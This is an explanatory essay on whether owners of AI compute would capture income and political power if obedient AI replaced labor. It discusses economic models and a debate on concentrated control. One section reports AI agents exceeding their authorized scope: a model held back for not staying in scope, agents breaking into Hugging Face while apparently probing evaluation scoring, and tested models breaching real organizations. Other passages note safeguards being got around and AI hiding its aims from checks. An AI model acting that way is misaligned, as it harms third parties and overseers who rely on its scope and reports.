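# Compute Ownership and Power When Aligned AI Replaces Labor

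## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

In writing about artificial intelligence, "compute" mostly means specialized AI chips and the data centers that house and power them. Some economists and AI researchers argue that compute could become the most important asset in the world economy, because an AI system that can do a person's job turns chips and electricity into work. On that view, the owners of the chips would get most of the income and much of the political power.

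The argument has seven steps. Steps 1 to 5 are premises, step 6 should follow from them, and step 7 needs its own support. The italicized question after each step tests that step.

1. AI systems do what their operators want. This property is operator alignment, and a system can have it whether or not the results are good for anyone else. *Does owning compute mean commanding the AI that runs on it?*
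2. AI, with robots where needed, can do nearly all the work that people now do for pay. Such AI is labor-replacing AI; many sources call it AGI, for artificial general intelligence. *Why would income go to compute once AI can do all the work?*
3. The amount of work AI does depends on the compute it runs on. The question under step 2 tests this step too.
4. Compute stays scarce, and people can own it. *Would compute stay scarce, or would income pass to something else?*
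5. A small number of owners hold most of it. *Who owns and who uses AI compute now?*
6. So the owners of compute receive most income. This stands or falls with the answers under steps 2, 4 and 5.
7. The owners can turn that income into political power. *Would wealth from compute become political power?*

Step 2 differs from the other steps because labor-replacing AI does not exist yet. The economic models assume it and derive what would follow, so the whole argument is conditional on it. Each proposed remedy targets a particular step. A legal cap on holdings would break step 5, a tax on compute would weaken step 6, and grants of compute or company shares to the public would change who the owners are in steps 5 and 6.

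The argument also makes an unstated switch from operators in step 1 to owners in step 6, and these can be different people. A developer that rents a data center controls the AI running there, but the data center's owner collects the rent. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, from the research organization Epoch AI, separates its estimates of how much compute the leading AI developers use from how much they own.

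### Why more chips mean more AI workers

Today's AI models are very large collections of numbers called parameters. During training, chips process an enormous body of text and other data, adjusting the parameters bit by bit until the model's outputs are good. Running the trained model is called inference. The parameters stay fixed, and the chips use them to compute a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Engineers measure the computation in both training and inference in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

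Training a leading model is expensive, but running another copy of it is cheap, a point that Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* puts at the center of its case. A company that has trained one good AI accountant therefore has as many AI accountants as its chips can run. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects that the hardware used to train a powerful model could afterwards run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

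How many workers would a given stock of chips provide? Epoch AI tried the sum for OpenAI in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025). It goes like this:

- OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and serves as a unit for adding up different chips. That many could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day.
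- GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Combining this with figures on ChatGPT's traffic gives about 19 trillion tokens a day.
- A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. Dividing one number by the other gives some 80 million workers.
- On software tasks that take a person an hour, though, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens. An eight-hour day then costs 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the same chips supply only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

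Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The figure covers only tasks that AI could already do, so it does not mean 7 million jobs. Step 3 relies on the form of the calculation, in which doubling the chips doubles the number of workers if the model and its efficiency stay fixed. No country can double its population in a year, but Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022.

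A newer estimate, Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory to calculate how many AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) future hardware could run. This memory is the component that currently limits AI chip production. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes the estimate as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on leading models, using memory shipped through 2027, or billions on cheaper, more efficient models. Li and Bye think these agents could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do today, although slow data center construction could delay this.

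An owner can also use the extra compute to run AIs faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that an imagined leading company will use 6 percent of its compute to run about a million AI copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Those copies do as much total thinking as 50 million copies at human speed, but they are more useful for a project whose steps must be done in order. The advantage is limited because, as Amodei notes, a fast AI may still have to wait for the physical world or for slower software.

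Step 3 needs one qualification. The quantity of AI labor depends on the number of chips and on how much work each one does, which engineers keep increasing. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen even faster, about 13-fold a year since 2023 on Epoch AI's measurements. Such gains leave the owners' relative positions unchanged if everyone shares them, but if one company keeps them to itself, a count of its chips understates its AI workforce.

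### Labor share and capital share

Economists divide national income into the labor share, which people earn by working, and the capital share, which they earn by owning things. Compute is one kind of asset, so compute rent, the payment for using compute over some period, belongs to the capital share.

Suppose an economy produces goods worth 100 a year. Workers receive 60 and the owners of machines, buildings and land receive 40, so the labor share is 60 percent. Firms then bring in AI and output rises to 200, with 70 going to workers and 130 to owners. Wages have gone up, but the labor share has dropped to 35 percent.

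*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which models how AI and population aging together affect an economy, shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Workers start with 53 percent of output in its baseline. Adding 10 percent to the stock of AI raises wages by about 0.35 percent and output by about 1.38 percent, so the labor share falls by about 1 percent of its initial value. Step 6 is a claim about shares in this sense, so evidence that wages are rising wouldn't refute it.

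The capital share is also limited, because it doesn't show who the owners are. The 130 in the example could go to a single family or, through pension funds, to everybody.

### Where the claim comes from

An early version of the claim, from 2023, did not assume that AI would replace labor. In *Computational Power and AI*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Vipra and Myers West described compute as "profoundly monopolized at key points in the supply chain". Chips were so scarce at the time that Microsoft was reportedly rationing access to its own hardware. A start-up that wanted to build a large model had to get its compute through a deal with a big technology company. Vipra and Myers West argued that this dependence let the dominant firms extract rents and added to their economic and political power. Their argument covers steps 4 and 5 and a modest form of step 7. *The Concentration of Artificial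 Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds a feedback loop to this argument, in which access to compute yields better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute.

Step 2 came from a different source, a December 2024 essay by Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, on what capital would be worth after AGI. A revised version became a chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, the series of essays he wrote with Luke Drago in 2025. The chapter's thesis is that AI will make the non-human factors of production more important than the human ones, and that today's power structures may become permanent as a result, leaving outsiders no way to rise. Elsewhere in the series, Drago and Laine add a political mechanism by analogy with oil states: governments and companies lose their reason to invest in people once they no longer earn anything from people's work.

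These essays are about capital in general. Drago and Laine expect land, energy, factories and robots to keep their value alongside compute, and they write that landlords and energy companies could earn more than ever. The narrower claim, that the income goes to compute in particular, is stated most clearly in an economic model. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives a labor share that tends to zero while most income goes to the owners of compute. He cites *The Intelligence Curse* only as one of several "world-building exercises" and places his own work beside earlier models of the transition to AGI by Anton Korinek and co-authors, so the economics didn't develop from the essays. That the two lines of work reached a similar conclusion gives it mild support, although both assume from the start that AI replaces labor.

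Later models have mostly been used to look for the conditions under which the conclusion holds. In the model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), the physical concentration of compute matters only if compute keeps earning rents. Those rents shrink to almost nothing when a fixed stock of compute is one input among others, but rise when compute sets a hard limit on how much the economy can produce. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on step 4, which the essays discuss only briefly.

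### Income, ownership and power

Unequal income, concentrated ownership and unaccountable power are different conditions, though people often conflate them when discussing AI and inequality. They are easy to distinguish in an imaginary country of 1,000 households whose entire compute is 1,000 identical racks of chips.

How evenly compute is owned doesn't determine how equal incomes are or whether voters can remove those in power. Suppose each household owns one rack and elections are free, but a hundred households find much better uses for their racks and earn ten times as much as their neighbors. Income is then very unequal, even though compute ownership is perfectly even and voters can still remove the government. If a single public fund instead owns all the racks, pays every household the same dividend, and has managers whom voters can dismiss, ownership is extremely concentrated, but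 incomes are equal and power is accountable. In a third case, each household again owns one rack and earns the same income from it, but a general cancels the elections with the help of military AI that he runs on rented racks. He then answers to nobody, despite owning no chips himself.

In practice, each condition can lead to the others. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country whose AI has a foreign owner. In the simulation, foreigners end up owning about 70 percent of the country's capital even when the owner's rent stays near an eighth of output, and more than 95 percent if the AI sector takes a growing share of output. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they show how a moderate income can build up into dominant ownership. Writers are more cautious about the step from wealth to power. In *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the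 careers organization 80,000 Hours, Hadshar fears that extreme wealth could let a few people bypass existing institutions, but grants that laws and institutions might limit such power.

Oil states come closest to a real test, and the examples in *The Intelligence Curse* don't all support the same conclusion. Norway resembles the country with the public fund. Its state holds more than $1.7 trillion in oil wealth, over $300,000 per person, and it remains a democracy. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had autocratic rulers and similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Oman spent heavily on public services, and its child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

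## Does owning compute mean commanding the AI that runs on it?

Step 1 of the argument assumes operator alignment, and the later steps depend on it. Someone who owns a million chips does not have a workforce if the AI running on them ignores instructions.

*Machines of Faithful Obedience*, an essay about the dangers that would remain even with obedient AI, sets a demanding standard for obedience. The AI must follow both the wording and the intent of its instructions, even in new situations, and people must be able to get a truthful account of what it did and why. It doesn't have to love humanity, and it may be capable of carrying out harmful orders. An AI could therefore meet the standard while helping its operator plan a coup, as long as it followed the operator's intent and reported truthfully on what it did.

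An owner needs more obedient AI to hold power than to earn income. To earn income, the AI only has to be obedient enough for customers to pay for it. They already do: Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). But a ruler who replaces soldiers with AI has to trust it with orders that he can't check first or take back afterwards. An error rate of one in a thousand tasks might be acceptable for accounting but disastrous in an army.

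### AI that obeys and AI that refuses

Developers can also train AI to refuse some orders, whoever gives them. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* suggests requiring government AI to put the constitution and other laws ahead of its instructions, because officials have sometimes protected the public by disobeying. Edward Snowden leaked evidence of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false and did not report an attack. A government with an endless supply of obedient AI would no longer depend on people like them, and it probably wouldn't choose AI that behaves as they did.

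AI that puts the law first would barely affect step 6, because most paid work is lawful and the owners could still collect the income. It would weaken step 7, in which income becomes political power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* lists an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders as one of three main risk factors for a coup. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, and AI that refuses to take part would restore that obstacle.

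How well an AI's refusals constrain the owner of the compute depends on who controls the model. Somebody with enough chips and a copy of the model's parameters can train it to stop refusing, or run a different model that was never trained to refuse. A ruler who can change the law can get around a refusal to follow unlawful orders by making those orders lawful. Forethought also warns of secret loyalties, where an AI appears to serve its operator but serves someone else.

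*Machines of Faithful Obedience* accepts that some bad AI will exist, but argues that the world could handle it if the vast majority of the compute used for inference runs AI that obeys responsible people, and if defensive uses of AI have a large enough advantage over offensive ones. So even with alignment solved, safety would partly depend on who has the compute.

The AI could also be value-aligned, meaning that it acts on what is good for people in general. Step 1 would then fail, because the owner might be able to switch the AI off but couldn't direct it against everyone else. Such an AI may be no harder to build than one that follows a single person's wishes. In the discussion under *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad*, one commenter argues that an AI able to interpret one person's wishes properly could do the same for humanity, so the choice depends on the institutions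 around the project. Another thinks common human values would be the easier target, because they are better documented and more stable than one person's wishes.

Seth Herd, who writes about alignment on the forum LessWrong, expects the first AGIs to follow orders. His reason, given in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, is that the people in charge of AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone's combined values.

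### Do current models obey?

The most capable models don't obey reliably enough for their own developers. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This was a failure of operator alignment, because OpenAI could not count on the model to do only what its operators had permitted.

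Anthropic made a related admission in October, in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), the company warned that autonomous AI can produce unintended results and gave recent cybersecurity incidents as an example. Two incidents from that summer show how differently control can fail:

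- OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. Their operators had not asked for that.
- Anthropic's models breached three real organizations during tests that people had configured wrongly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Here at least part of the fault was human. An obedient AI can still do damage if the operator sets the task up badly.

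None of this has stopped AI from earning money, because a person usually checks the output before anything depends on it. In the comments under *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, its author makes this point and doubts that this checking will last long. He worries most about partial success, in which AI seems safe enough to deploy and the serious exceptions turn up afterwards.

One commenter there is more pessimistic, arguing that competition could push companies to deploy AI they know is misaligned, and that a capable AI could pass every check while hiding other aims. If so, passing tests would be weak evidence for step 1. For now, the step holds well enough to support a large business, but we are assuming it will still hold in a future where an owner would rely on AI to keep power.

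### Who can start, stop, direct and see the work

Even if the AI obeys its operator, it may not obey the owner of the chips, because up to six parties stand between the hardware and the finished work.

| Party | Can start or stop | Can direct | Can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Chooses who rents the chips and can end the lease on its terms | Nothing, unless it also runs the AI | Payments and total usage |
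| Data-center operator | Can cut power, cooling or network connections | Nothing inside the AI | Electricity use, volume of traffic, hardware faults |
| Cloud tenant | Starts and stops programs on the rented machines | Which models run, and for whom | Its own programs and records |
| Model developer | Grants or withdraws access to models it hosts | The model's training and the limits on its use | Requests and answers on its own service |
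| End user | Starts and stops individual tasks | The task, within the developer's limits | The results |
| Government with jurisdiction | Can order any of the others to stop | Legal duties and conditions of use | Whatever it can compel the others to hand over |

One company often appears in several of these rows. Google owns chips, runs data centers and develops models, so it is both the owner and the operator for its own AI. Where the roles are separate, a party that owns no chips can cut off a large chip owner's access to the AI.

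SpaceX owns hundreds of thousands of AI chips and bought Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. After the purchase, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed November 12 as the date. SpaceX's chips could not replace that access, because running OpenAI's models also requires the models' parameters, which OpenAI keeps. However, a user who can switch to an equally good model loses little when access ends.

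Governments can cut off more than one company's access. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, would need an export license to use them, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The government was concerned that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. CNN identified the partner as Amazon, which also invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute.

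Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but complied, and both models went offline for users worldwide, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 then returned to general use, while Mythos 5 went only to vetted American organizations. In the same period, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

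For nearly three weeks the department decided who could use the chips and the models, though it owned neither. Its power had legal limits. In March the Defense Secretary had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation the government usually reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. An appeals court refused to suspend the label, but a federal judge in a separate case later paused it. These disputes are good evidence that a state can stop AI labor within its reach, but weaker evidence that it can make a developer's AI do work the developer has trained it to refuse.

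### A laboratory that rents its chips

Anthropic's lease with SpaceX is a good test of who commands the labor when owner and tenant disagree, because SpaceX also competes with Anthropic by developing its own AI model, Grok. In a prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX describes using its compute for its own AI while giving outside customers access to selected capacity.

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings on the lease. In June, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips. By October, the monthly payment had risen to about $3.1 billion, due once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, for a total of up to $120.5 billion by some point in 2029. Neither company can cancel one agreement before January 2027 or the other before March 2027. After those dates, either can leave with 90 days' notice.

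Now imagine that in April 2027 SpaceX wants Anthropic's AI to stop serving some customer, or to work on a SpaceX project, and Anthropic refuses. The lease gives SpaceX no obvious way to instruct the AI. What it can do is give notice:

1. For the next 90 days the chips go on working for Anthropic, which pays roughly another $9.3 billion in rent.
2. Anthropic uses the time to move work to other suppliers. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancelable, Infobae reports, except for serious breaches that a party fails to correct.
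3. In July SpaceX gets its chips back without Anthropic's models. It can run Grok on them or find another tenant.
4. Anthropic still has its models, but it has fewer chips to run them on and so a smaller AI workforce.

Throughout the dispute, Anthropic directs the work, and SpaceX controls only how much of it can continue after July. SpaceX could break the contract and cut the power immediately, leaving Anthropic to sue. But SpaceX still wouldn't have the models unless it had copied their parameters, which are on its machines while the models run. An owner's physical control therefore matters most where courts are weak and the tenant has protected its models badly.

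The threat to cancel is also stronger when chips are scarce. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily find other customers for the capacity because of the shortage. A few days earlier Musk, its chief executive, had said that SpaceX asked for the short lease. He promised Anthropic a reasonable way out, but CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic* reports that he also said SpaceX might need the compute back if it became "super tight". Anthropic told investors that failing to secure enough compute would put both the training and the sale of its models at significant risk.

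If chips were plentiful, compute owners would depend on their customers instead. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money from renting out AI compute. One customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of its revenue in the third quarter. In November, an unconfirmed summary of an analysts' meeting suggested that the lease would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. By mid-November, there was no report of either side giving notice.

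So far, SpaceX receives a large income from AI whose work it doesn't direct. This supports the argument's claim about income but weakens its claim about power, at least for owners who only rent out their chips.

Compute owners don't necessarily gain command by investing in the AI company that rents from them, either. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic and invest in it. But Anthropic's prospectus, the *S-1*, describes a class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that has no votes except where the law requires them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the same document that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special share of their own. A few people can thus command a very large AI workforce while renting much of the compute it runs on.

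### Would obedient AI in few hands be so bad?

If alignment succeeds, a small number of people may end up giving the orders, whether as owners, developers or heads of government. A common view on LessWrong is that this would go very badly. *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* describes a scenario in which the first people with access to a very powerful AI use it to make themselves smarter and immortal, and then to gather more resources, above all compute. Several such people would probably fight each other, and the fight would favor whoever is willing to do anything to win.

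Herd and a writer called cousin_it debate the question in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few*, focusing on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They revised their statements in response to each other for about ten rounds and still disagreed when they published them.

cousin_it argues from history that people fare worse the more absolute their ruler's power is. King Leopold II was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese, over whom he had far more power. He at least wanted Congolese labor. A ruler with obedient AI would need nobody's labor, so cousin_it compares his subjects to the Native Americans, whom the early United States did not need either. The AI wouldn't restrain him, because rulers prefer advisers who agree with them. As a recent example cousin_it cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it in any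 way.

Herd takes the minority view, which he sets out more fully in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. He accepts that power and cruelty have gone together in the past, but he blames the struggle for power more than power itself. In his view, someone whose AI had no rival would have nothing to fear and could make everybody rich while giving up almost nothing. Herd believes most people have more goodwill than malice, so he expects a secure ruler to behave well and even to become a better person over time. He estimates a 1 to 10 percent risk of a truly horrible outcome under the people most likely to gain control, but stresses that he is very uncertain.

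He also thinks that sharing such AI widely would be worse. An AI that can invent weapons and build better AI gives its user ever-growing power, and with enough users, one of them will eventually attack. Preventing that would require surveillance of everyone, and whoever ran the surveillance would hold the concentrated power that sharing was supposed to avoid. cousin_it replies that defenses improve too. If someone designs a virus in a basement, someone else's AI can design the cure. A commenter objects that defense has to work against every weapon anyone ever invents, since a single one without a defense could be enough. That objection seems strong to me for AI at the level Herd has in mind, but much weaker for today's models, which Herd would still like to see widely available.

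Herd's trust in human nature has drawn the sharpest replies. One reader of his essay called it wishful thinking and summed it up as "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The reader argued that a good person doesn't hurt others even when there is something to gain, and that removing the gain doesn't make a bad person good. Herd answered that his argument only requires rulers to have more empathy than sadism, in a world where they have no profit left to seek. cousin_it cites homelessness, which rich societies could easily prevent but don't, as a reason to expect limited goodwill. Herd thinks even 1 percent of a vastly larger economy would give people more than they have ever had.

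Neither cousin_it nor Herd has direct evidence of how secure and absolute power changes people, because nobody has ever held it. Every ruler in cousin_it's examples had rivals and limited resources, and Herd can't point to anyone whom such power made kinder. Both would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, or that it follow human values instead of one person's orders.

Both cousin_it and Herd also fear rivalry among a few powerful people. cousin_it expects that helping the public would put an owner at a disadvantage, so the owners who care least about the public would win. Herd expects competition to bring out the worst in powerful people. He is optimistic about a single secure ruler or a small group that cooperates, but not about several companies and governments competing with separate fleets of chips.

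## Why would income go to compute once AI can do all the work?

Someone has to pay for the chips that AI runs on, no matter who directs it. Step 6 of the argument is the claim that this payment will keep growing until it makes up most of the income in the economy. Restrepo, a Yale economist, makes the most careful case for this claim with a model he wrote for a conference volume on the economics of transformative AI. He discloses that he has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, but anyone can check the model's algebra.

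### A model where compute can do any job

The model starts from a list of every kind of work the economy uses. People can do each kind, and so can computers, given enough compute:

*work done = hours of human labor + compute used ÷ α*

Here α (alpha) is the compute it takes to replicate one hour of human work. If AI needs 50 units of compute to do what an accountant does in an hour, α for accounting is 50. As long as AI can't do a job at all, α for that job is infinite.

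Restrepo then makes two assumptions. The first, labor-replacing AI, is that α eventually becomes finite and settles at a fixed value for every kind of work. He includes therapy and nursing because he argues that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. Using AI for such work may still be wasteful if α is very high, so he assumes only that AI could do everything. The second assumption is that total compute, Q, grows without limit.

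Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Work is a *bottleneck* if, with a fixed amount of it, the economy would eventually stop growing or the price of that work would rise without limit. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. Work is *supplementary* if the economy could grow forever with a fixed amount of it while its price stayed within bounds. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples of supplementary work.

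AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose only people maintain the power grid. As compute grows, AI does more and more of everything else, but the hours of grid maintenance stay the same. Each extra hour of maintenance becomes more valuable, until it is worth more than the compute needed to replicate it. Someone will then move compute to grid maintenance, though people may go on doing it too. Supplementary work can remain entirely human, because its value may never rise high enough to justify the compute.

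Once AI works on every kind of task, an hour of human labor is worth whatever compute it saves. A person who replaces 50 units of compute frees those 50 units for something else, so the economy can count that person as 50 extra units. People do best in whichever job saves the most compute. Write H for the whole workforce valued this way, and A for the output that one unit of compute yields. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that twice as much of every kind of work gives twice the output, and so output becomes

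*Y = A(Q + H)*

If people still do some supplementary work that AI doesn't, the formula gains another term:

*Y = A(Q + H) + N*

Now H counts only the people who compete with AI, and N is what the others contribute. N can be at most what the compute needed to replace these others would otherwise have produced. If they cost more than that, somebody would automate their work.

In an economy that needs both people and machines, more machines make each person more productive, and wages rise with growth. In Restrepo's limit, the contributions of people and compute are added together, as the plus sign between Q and H shows, so extra compute doesn't raise the value of an hour of human work. That hour earns A times the compute it saves. The wage can't fall to zero, because compute is costly, but it can't grow as fast as the economy either.

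### The labor share in numbers

Take the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, A is 1, and the whole workforce is worth 100 units of compute.

| Compute (Q) | Output | Wages | Income of compute owners | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

Wages stay constant in this table, so the labor share, H/(Q + H), shrinks only because the rest of the economy grows. Supplementary work doesn't help much. If a fifth of the workforce did such work and earned 15 in total instead of 20, total wages would be 95 regardless of the amount of compute.

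How far away this limit is depends on how much compute it takes to replicate a worker. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹. On those numbers, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the computers, so labor would still earn nearly all income even if the formula already applied. But replicating a worker may take much less compute than a brain uses. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers at OpenAI implies about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per worker per day, at least 200 times less than a brain performs in eight hours. That estimate covers only jobs AI could already do, which presumably need less compute than the rest. Nobody knows the compute requirement, α, for the hardest jobs, which set wages in this model.

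To cover physical work, Restrepo defines compute, Q, as computing capacity together with the energy that such work needs, and he assumes that computers can control whatever machines it requires. His result is therefore that income goes to whatever replaces labor, not just to computing capacity. The model doesn't show how the owners of chips, robots and power stations would divide that income. The split depends on which of these stays scarce.

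### Why comparative advantage doesn't prevent it

A common objection is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Under David Ricardo's principle, two countries can both gain from trade if each makes what it can make at the lowest relative cost, even if one is better at making everything. In the slides for *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo illustrates the objection by asking why AI shouldn't make the bread and leave the wine to us.

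Suppose a meal is one loaf of bread and one bottle of wine, and 100 people can each make one loaf or one bottle a day. AI needs 1 unit of compute to make a loaf and 10 to make a bottle, so people have the comparative advantage in wine.

- With no compute, 50 people bake and 50 make wine. They produce 50 meals and keep them all.
- With 100 units of compute, AI bakes 100 loaves and the people make 100 bottles, which gives 100 meals. This is the division of labor that Ricardo's principle suggests.
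- With 10,000 units, AI could bake 10,000 loaves, but there would be only 100 bottles to go with them. It is better for AI to make wine as well. Each further meal costs 11 units of compute, so the extra 9,900 units add 900 meals, for a total of 1,000.

In the last case, each person still makes wine and saves 10 units of compute a day, which is worth 10/11 of a meal. The workers keep their comparative advantage and their jobs, but together they earn about 91 of the 1,000 meals, or 9 percent of income. With ten times more compute, they would still earn 91 meals, but their share would fall to about 1 percent.

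Ricardo's principle guarantees no more than this. Restrepo points out in a footnote that it doesn't require both countries to specialize. A country that is large enough makes both goods, and its costs set the prices at which the small country trades.

### Could wages still end up higher than today?

Total wages in the example rose from 50 meals to 91. Restrepo proves a general version of this with a thought experiment. Suppose a small but representative group of workers moves to a zone without AI, where they work exactly as people did before AI. They would produce what they used to earn, while the rest of the economy would lose what they earn now. A competitive economy already arranges its work to produce as much as possible, so the move can't increase total output. The workers must therefore earn at least as much now as they did before AI.

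The proof requires labor and compute to be the only scarce inputs. If production also takes land, people in the AI-free zone have to outbid the AI economy for it, and they may end up poorer than people were before AI. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds in a footnote that even if it didn't, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise, and people own those inputs just as they own their labor.

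That second answer works for the population as a whole, but wages could fall while rents rose by more, which would hurt people who rent their homes and own no land.

Whether workers gain from automation also depends on the starting point of the comparison. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note in *Discussion*, their formal comment on Restrepo's paper, that he compares full automation with no automation at all. Today's workers already use computers, and it is unclear whether they would gain from going the rest of the way to full automation. The comment cites work by Autor and Thompson showing that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

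Individual workers could do badly even if total wages rose. If compute is the limiting factor, AI takes over tasks gradually, and people have time to move to the tasks that remain. If compute is plentiful and automation depends on better algorithms, the change comes in jumps. Workers may earn a large premium for the last task in their profession that AI can't do, because nobody else can supply that work. In Restrepo's model, their wage drops to the cost of the compute needed for that task as soon as an algorithm can do it.

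### Why saving used to raise wages

In Restrepo's model, compute simply grows. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) starts from the people whose saving and investment make capital grow. It takes up the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to increase because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a future with full automation.

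Economists call capital and labor gross complements if an increase in capital lowers capital's share of income, and gross substitutes if it raises that share. They measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms increase their machines per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines. Capital and labor are complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

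Suppose capital earns 40 percent of income and the amount of capital per worker doubles. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is constant at 0.5, the capital share falls to 25 percent, because the return on each machine falls by more than half relative to wages. If the elasticity is 2, the share rises to about 49 percent.

Trammell and Patel illustrate the first case with a few families who own all the oases in a desert. One family can get richer by digging another well. But if they all dig enough wells, water becomes so cheap that the families earn less than before, and everyone else has plenty to drink. Capital has worked much the same way. A third hammer adds little to what a worker can produce, so when the rich saved more, they lowered their own returns and raised wages.

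The evidence for this account of the past is good. Trammell and Patel cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust support for low substitutability between capital and labor, at least in the United States. They add that the capital share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent, and that inventors have mainly looked for ways to save labor, which suggests that labor was the scarce input.

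In a passage quoted by Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, Piketty defends himself by saying that an elasticity slightly above 1 would be enough to explain recent decades, though he finds weaker unions and globalization more plausible causes. Equitable Growth's *Thomas Piketty, depreciation and the elasticity of substitution* describes another difficulty. The economist Matthew Rognlie argued that Piketty's story needs an elasticity above 1 after subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out capital, and that this net elasticity is always lower than the usual one.

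However, those 2,419 estimates describe machines that needed people to run them, repair them or sell what they made, not an economy with labor-replacing AI. Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can produce every good or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. A robot that can use the third hammer itself removes the reason returns used to fall. Low substitutability in the past is therefore no argument against their forecast and, if anything, means the change would be larger.

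### How the gap between owners would widen

A high capital share makes incomes unequal only to the extent that ownership is unequal. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's capital earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. That would exceed the highest income Gini on record for any country, South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

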